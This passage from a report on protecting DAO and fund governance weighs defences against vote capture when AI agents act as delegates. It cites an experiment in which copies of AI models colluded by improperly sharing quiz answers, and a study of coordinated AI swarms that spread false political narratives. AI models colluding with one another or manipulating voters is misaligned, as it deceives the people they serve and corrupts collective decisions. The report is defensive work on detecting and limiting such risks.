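An institution can keep a register of the operators who run agents, because one operator may have any number of accounts. Each operator gives its legal name, lists its agents and declares who owns it. The institution can then limit the total votes that each operator's agents cast. If the fund set the limit at 500,000 votes, at least seven operators would have to share the 3.5 million votes that AI delegates cast.

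However, one person could set up seven companies. Johnson acknowledges the same weakness in the protocol for AI agents that gives newcomers little influence. The protocol caps the weight of each identity, but an operator can spread influence over many identities and keep each one below the cap. Johnson adds that an agent with more compute can take part more often, earn a better reputation and so gain more influence. The cap reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

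Public registries of agents do not yet reliably prevent one operator from registering under many identities. *Toward Web 4.0* finds that no current standard does, including ERC-8004 and the newer ERC-8126, which checks agents in several ways and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100.

Limits per operator work best where a false declaration has consequences. A pension fund can require declarations by contract, audit the operators and sue one that lied. As Reid and colleagues explain, when agents meet in open environments, an organisation has fewer controls of its own and depends on shared rules and public infrastructure. A DAO without legal agreements can cancel an operator's delegated votes if it discovers a hidden link, but the operator can return under another name.

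### Variety among models

An institution can limit the share of its delegates' votes that any one model accounts for. *More than Independent* (2026) provides some evidence that this helps. In its experiment, copies of AI models took a quiz. Each copy had only some of the answers, so the copies could do better by improperly sharing them. On average across five models, the rate of collusion rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the results for each model alone would suggest, because copies of each model formed their own community.

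A quiz is very different from a vote on a treasury, and different models often make the same errors. Using a variety of models therefore protects better against one provider's interference than against mistakes that all models share. Requiring variety may also force some members to give up the model that represents them best.

Any such rule depends on operators disclosing which model they use, along with its version and default instructions. An operator could lie, and checking is difficult. *Toward Web 4.0* describes three ways to do it:

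- **Mathematical proof.** The operator proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 150 seconds per text token. The 2,000 tokens that an agent writes in the earlier cost example would take about three and a half days.
- **Challenge.** The answer stands unless someone reruns the model and disputes it within a set time. This is practical for larger models but requires at least one honest person to check.
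- **Trusted hardware.** A special chip certifies what it ran. This is the fastest method, and members have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Disclosure has a cost too. Anyone who wants to manipulate the delegates learns which model to test drafts on.

### A cap on the AI share of votes

*Toward Web 4.0* proposes a broader limit, which would cap the combined voting power of all AI agents at a fixed fraction of the total. No DAO enforces such a cap. An institution would first have to distinguish AI voters from human ones, and a person who always votes as an agent instructs would still count as human.

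In the fund, the cap could have the opposite of its intended effect. AI delegates cast 35% of the votes, mostly for small holders. To reduce their share to 20%, the fund would have to count each of their votes as slightly less than half a vote, which would cut their total from 3.5 million votes to about 1.6 million. The total for all voters would fall to 8.1 million, and the two largest voters, with 4.3 million, would then have a majority. The Nakamoto coefficient would drop from 3 to 2.

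A cap makes more sense where AI systems vote for themselves or for their operators. Where AI systems represent members, limits on each operator and each model do less harm than a cap, because members can switch to another delegate and keep their full votes.

### Two chambers

In a two-chamber system, a proposal must pass both a body that votes by stake and one in which each person has one vote. The fund's three largest voters would still win in the first chamber, but they would need the votes of about 1,500 small holders to win in the second. The small holders, in turn, could not take the large holders' money without the first chamber's consent. An outsider who can buy tokens and rent credentials must pay for both, so the second chamber adds little protection if credentials are cheap.

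Optimism put this into practice with a Token House, which votes by stake, and a Citizens' House, which gives each member one vote. Resistance to capture was one of the two stated goals of its governance. Some decisions belonged to one house, some needed both, and on others one house could veto what the other had approved. In July 2025, the Citizens' House had a week to veto software upgrades after the Token House had voted on them, according to Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b*. One member complained in reply that a veto is a "failsafe" and that citizens deserved a say before the vote.

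Whether a second chamber has a veto or must give its approval matters most when its members don't vote, because every proposal then passes under a veto and fails where approval is required. Optimism moved further towards the veto in its eighth governance season. *Optimism Launches Season 8 Governance Overhaul With 4 Stakeholder Groups* reports that most proposals would pass automatically unless members objected, and that users, applications and blockchains would be represented alongside token holders. Optimism's *Governance in Season 8* explains that this was meant to make governance accountable to more than financial interests while asking less of participants.

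Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* records that two upgrades passed under the new process that season. This shows that the process could approve proposals, but not that it could stop a harmful one. Optimism then paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. A member replying to Optimism's *Governance Update #12* listed the reasons as declining participation, changing risks and a need to streamline, and asked what would now stop a drift towards control by the wealthy.

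A member using the name getty.gfxlabs.eth also questioned how much power the two houses ever had, objecting in *Petition to Decentralize* that neither could execute code and that both relied on the Optimism Foundation even to create proposals. The petition passed. Two chambers offer limited protection if a third body decides what they may vote on. Optimism's experience is better evidence of how hard it is to keep a second chamber active than of how one would perform under attack.

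### Leaving with a share of the assets

A right to leave protects members who have lost a vote, if they notice in time. Suppose again that the fund's members can cash in their tokens for 30 cents each during the timelock. The outsider's net cost is $11.5 million, so members would have to withdraw more than $18.5 million to make the attack unprofitable. To do that, they would have to cash in about 62 million of the 90 million tokens that the outsider doesn't own, but they rarely vote with more than 10 million.

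AI delegates could help here even if their votes are unreliable. A member could instruct a delegate to cash in the member's stake whenever a proposal passes that would move more than a tenth of the treasury. This instruction leaves little room for the model's judgment. But if thousands of delegates follow it, a false alarm could empty the treasury.

The same right also attracts people who have no interest in the institution. If the fund's token fell to 25 cents, anyone could buy it and cash it in for 30 cents. The fund might then have to sell long-term investments to pay these buyers. It could restrict withdrawals to members who held tokens before the disputed proposal, but then members who joined later couldn't withdraw.

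The right to fork (copy the institution and continue separately) was enough for Steem's dissenters. Members of an institution with a large treasury also need rules that let them take their share of it when they leave.

### Why no measure in the Delphi study was both effective and feasible

Experts who have compared a wider range of defences are not optimistic. Gollwitzer (2026), in *AI swarms and democracy*, reports a Delphi study of AI swarms. These are coordinated networks of AI agents that have persistent identities, adapt to people's responses and work across platforms. In the first round, 63 experts from eight fields proposed threats, countermeasures and opportunities. In the second, 47 of them rated the resulting 105 statements, and 44 then re-rated the statements that lacked consensus.

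The experts considered 29 of 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives the most likely threat, and swayed elections the most severe but least likely. They rated none of the 39 countermeasures both effective and feasible. Those they thought most effective, including proof of personhood and legal liability for platforms, scored low on feasibility, more for political than technical reasons.

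These ratings are for whole democracies, and a single institution has an easier task. A pension fund, for example, can require its members to prove who they are without persuading a parliament or a social media company. But it cannot make platforms liable for the messages swarms send its members, so it still depends on others to protect the discussion before a vote.

The study also can't show which measures work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that the Delphi method establishes what experts agree on, and that researchers often mistake this agreement for proof that a measure works. Proof of personhood may be less effective than the experts think if renting credentials becomes common.

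### The order of testing

An institution should test its defences before it relies on them, beginning with the votes because the later steps use those figures.

1. Measure who decides the votes now, and keep the figures for comparison.
2. Calculate what a takeover would cost an outsider and the largest voter, with and without each proposed defence.
3. Ask volunteers to get past the identity checks, for example by lending one another credentials or registering two agents under different names.
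4. Rerun old proposals on the delegates' models, and find out what happens if one provider withdraws its service.
5. Check who can propose, carry out or cancel a decision. Compare past results with what happened afterwards, since Balietti and colleagues warn that a DAO may not honour votes held off the blockchain.
6. Estimate the worst harm a captured vote could still do, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
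7. Choose the defences and rehearse an attack against them.

For the rehearsal, a few trusted people could submit a harmless proposal with an obvious fault, such as a payment of $1 to an unexplained account. They would record how long it takes anyone to object, and whether the people with a veto respond before the timelock ends. *AI swarms threaten democracy* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) reports that researchers consider simulating swarm attacks in advance, and practising for them continuously, to be one of the most effective measures.

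After a defence takes effect, the assessor can repeat the first measurements. Fábrega and colleagues have published software for calculating voting-bloc entropy and a public dashboard that updates weekly. They also describe Optimism's plans to use the measure in a governance experiment. But no single figure should become the target. If the votes that depend on the fund's most popular model fell from 2.6 million to 2.5 million, the Nakamoto coefficient would rise from 2 to 3, but the danger would be almost the same.

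Some signs of failure appear before anyone loses money.

| Sign | Defence that may have failed | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing of tokens jumps before a snapshot | Snapshot or look-back | Traders expect the price to fall |
| Sellers offer credentials cheaply | Proof of personhood | The credentials are fake |
| Several new operators stay just below the limit | Operator registration | Members of a popular service had to move elsewhere |
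| Delegates on different models begin to agree | Variety requirement | Recent proposals were uncontroversial |
| Participation in one chamber keeps falling | Two chambers | Members are satisfied |
| Nobody objects to the rehearsal proposal | Timelock and veto | Members noticed but thought $1 too little to matter |

A long period without attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because perhaps nobody has tried to attack yet. This was the case at Indexed Finance before its first attacker.
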